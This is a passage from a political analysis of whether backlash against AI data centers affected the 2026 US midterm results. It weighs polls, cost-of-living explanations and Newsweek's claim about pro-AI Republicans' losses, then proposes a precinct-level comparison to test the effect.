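Britschgi points to the rapid change in public opinion, the local ballot measures and the exit poll. He thinks the 3% of voters who put data centers first is more impressive than it looks, since nobody would have named data centers in 2024. He also argues that because voters mainly worry that data centers will raise their electricity bills, some of those who named the cost of living were also angry about data centers. He concedes that it would be "silly" to credit one issue with such a lopsided result, when voters disliked Trump and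 the Republicans on almost everything.

Before the election, operatives in both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly. Britschgi also cites an analysis by Dave Vorland, which found that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Britschgi argues that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats could no longer stand out by attacking them. That is plausible in Michigan, where both Senate candidates backed a moratorium. It fits Ohio less well, because Jon Husted had promoted data centers and Republicans spent nothing on ads about them, yet Brown's gain was about the same as the national shift. Vorland's result may also reflect campaigns running these ads where they expected a hard race.

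Four survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts made a more cautious case in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), first published in The Conversation. Despite the headline, they only "suggest" that the Democratic sweep and the rejection of data centers are related, and say Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry "may have contributed" to their losses. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centers in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. The survey shows that Republicans had supporters to lose over the issue, but not whether they lost them, because the researchers conducted it almost three months before the election.

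The most direct evidence that Democrats gained from the issue during the campaign comes from a post-election survey that Hart Research conducted for Climate Power, a climate advocacy group. It found that voters in battleground districts gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers. The group says neither party had an edge in August. Voters also said, by 56% to 20%, that Trump and the Republicans had put data centers ahead of the American people. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026), based on the group's memo, gives no sample size or question wording.

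If those figures are right, voters came to associate data centers with Republicans between August and November, a link Democrats had promoted in their advertising. But people who prefer a party tend to trust it on most subjects. Democrats won the national House vote by 14 points, so a general preference for them could explain a large part of the 21 points. The 56% to 20% result also comes from a question that sets data centers against "the American people," and few respondents would defend choosing data centers.

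### The case for a cost-of-living election

Lundry interprets the same polls as showing an affordability election rather than an AI election, with data centers as "the part of it voters could see." Unlike grocery prices, a 200-acre project next to their subdivision is something people can vote against, especially if they expect it to raise their power bills. This explains how data centers could lose so heavily on local ballots and still rank near the bottom of a list of national issues.

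Lundry has good evidence that prices mattered most. On the eve of the election, inflation was voters' top issue in YouGov's tracking poll, 19 points ahead of jobs and the economy and 23 points ahead of immigration. About 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years told Consumer Reports that their electric bill had gone up, and one in five Americans said they had cut back on groceries to pay it. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill.

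The evidence that people disliked data centers *because of* higher electricity bills is weaker. In TrueDot's survey, higher bills were the most common worry about data centers, but only 23% chose them. Another 15% chose harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. When the Massachusetts researchers asked opponents for their reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life. In Gallup's April interviews, opponents had also mentioned the use of resources far more often than costs. Concern about resources such as water doesn't fit easily into an election about affordability.

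Lundry's claim that the vote wasn't about AI is better supported. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) describes an April experiment that compared two versions of a question. When the question described data centers as powering "technologies such as artificial intelligence," 35% supported building them across the country and 55% were opposed. When it described them as places that store and process data, without mentioning AI, 37% were in support and 51% opposed. Some respondents must already have associated data centers with AI, so the experiment can't rule out AI as a cause of the opposition, but a strong dislike of the technology would probably have produced a larger difference between the two versions.

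Voters may also have been reacting to corruption, which neither "AI" nor "affordability" quite covers. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said the feeling that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% who said data centers themselves had. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election "was about costs and corruption." In his account, voters saw data center builders collecting tax breaks while their own bills rose, and concluded that the companies had worked the system, a kind of corruption they were already angry about.

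Britschgi and Lundry both think prices were the main issue and that data centers became part of it, but they disagree about whether data centers had any effect beyond that of prices. If a voter angry about a power bill would have voted against the Republicans anyway, learning about data centers gave the voter something to blame but didn't change the vote. If the voter had blamed nobody, or blamed environmental rules, an ad connecting the bill to a Republican senator could have changed the vote. According to Climate Power, voters in the Hart survey in November blamed data centers for worsening energy prices more than they blamed oil and gas companies or Trump. The survey result doesn't show how they would have voted otherwise.

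Each 1% of voters who switch from a Republican to a Democrat moves the margin by 2 points, so the 17-point shift since 2024 would require 8.5% of voters to switch. As a rough estimate, if the 3% who put data centers first had previously split evenly between the parties, and half of the Republicans among them switched, that would be 0.75% of voters, or 1.5 points of margin. This would be enough to decide a very close House seat but not any of the six statewide contests compared earlier, the closest of which Democrats won by 4.5 points. The effect could have been larger if voters who ranked data centers second or third also switched, and smaller if most of the 3% were already Democrats.

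### Were AI boosters likelier to lose?

Newsweek claimed that pro-AI lawmakers were the most likely to lose, based on the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost, 13 of whom were pro-AI. The article names all 13 but doesn't say how many House Republicans were pro-AI to begin with, so comparing their loss rate with other Republicans' requires assuming that number.

If b is the share of boosters among the House Republicans who ran for reelection, a booster was (13/2) × (1 − b)/b times as likely to lose as another Republican. The last column of the table shows how often at least 13 of the 15 losers would be boosters if the losers were drawn at random, regardless of their support for AI.

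| Boosters among House Republicans who ran | Boosters' risk of losing, compared with other Republicans | Chance of 13 or more boosters among 15 losers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.3 times | 3% |
| 70% | 2.8 times | 13% |
| 80% | 1.6 times | 40% |
| 90% | 0.7 times | 82% |

The actual share was probably somewhere in the lower three rows. Newsweek counts Husted as a booster, and his overall score was 3.2 on the 1-to-5 scale, so the cutoff for boosters can't be higher than that. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers. If their overall scores had a similar average and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.8 points, 71% to 90% of them would score above a cutoff between 3.0 and 3.2. Across that range of shares, Newsweek's 13 out of 15 is consistent with boosters being anywhere from somewhat less likely to lose than others to more than twice as likely.

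The defeated incumbents are better compared with Republicans in close seats than with all House Republicans, most of whom held seats they were never going to lose. The share of boosters among Republicans in close seats could be lower than the party's, because a member with a close race has reason to avoid an unpopular position. It could also be higher, because some of the party's fiercest critics of technology companies represent safe conservative areas. A fuller list of defeated incumbents would help too. If the share of boosters among comparable Republicans was 75%, chance would produce at least 13 boosters among 15 defeated incumbents about 24% of the time, but at least 39 among 45 (the same 87%) only about 4% of the time.

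Even a clear difference wouldn't show that AI caused it. Four of the 13 boosters came from Pennsylvania, where Democrats won full control of the state government and any Republican had a difficult year. Zach Nunn of Iowa, another of the 13, had more data centers in his district than any other Republican incumbent in a competitive race, but his district was competitive before anyone proposed them.

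Newsweek's Senate figure, two boosters among five defeated Republicans (40%), gives its argument even less support, because one of the two, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was not a sitting senator. Scripps News' *Cost of living, corruption top issues and voters deeply unhappy with Trump* (2026) identifies her as a House member running for the Senate. Husted is the only defeated sitting senator Newsweek names with a booster score. If Hinson was one of the five, he was one of four defeated senators.

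### Comparing places with and without data centers

Election returns could answer the question better than polls because they record how people voted. A researcher could compare precincts near a data center proposed after the 2024 election with precincts that had no project but had similar 2024 votes, incomes, density and electricity prices. If data centers moved votes, precincts near a project should have shifted further toward candidates who opposed it. If the election was about the cost of living in general, both groups should have shifted about equally, since living costs affect voters in both.

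Congressional districts are probably too large and too few to show whether the issue moved votes. In June, 40 of the 69 competitive House districts had data centers on the way. If swings typically varied by about 5 points between districts, the difference between those 40 and the other 29 would have to reach about 2.4 points to stand out from chance. An effect of 1 or 2 points could decide several seats and still go undetected. Precinct results may be more useful because there are many more precincts and their residents live closer to the projects.

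The comparison would still miss some effects, because statewide advertising and higher electricity bills reached voters in both kinds of precinct. If people far from any project also turned against Republicans over data centers, the comparison would understate the effect. A researcher could check for this by comparing similar areas on either side of a television market's boundary, where voters saw different amounts of advertising about data centers.

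The effect should also depend on the candidates, because voters who dislike data centers can only vote on the issue if the candidates disagree about it. It should be largest where one candidate still defended data centers and close to zero where both wanted a moratorium. Comparing these races would also test Britschgi's explanation for why Democrats who advertised against data centers did worse. If he is right, the ads should have worked in races where the Republican had not changed position.
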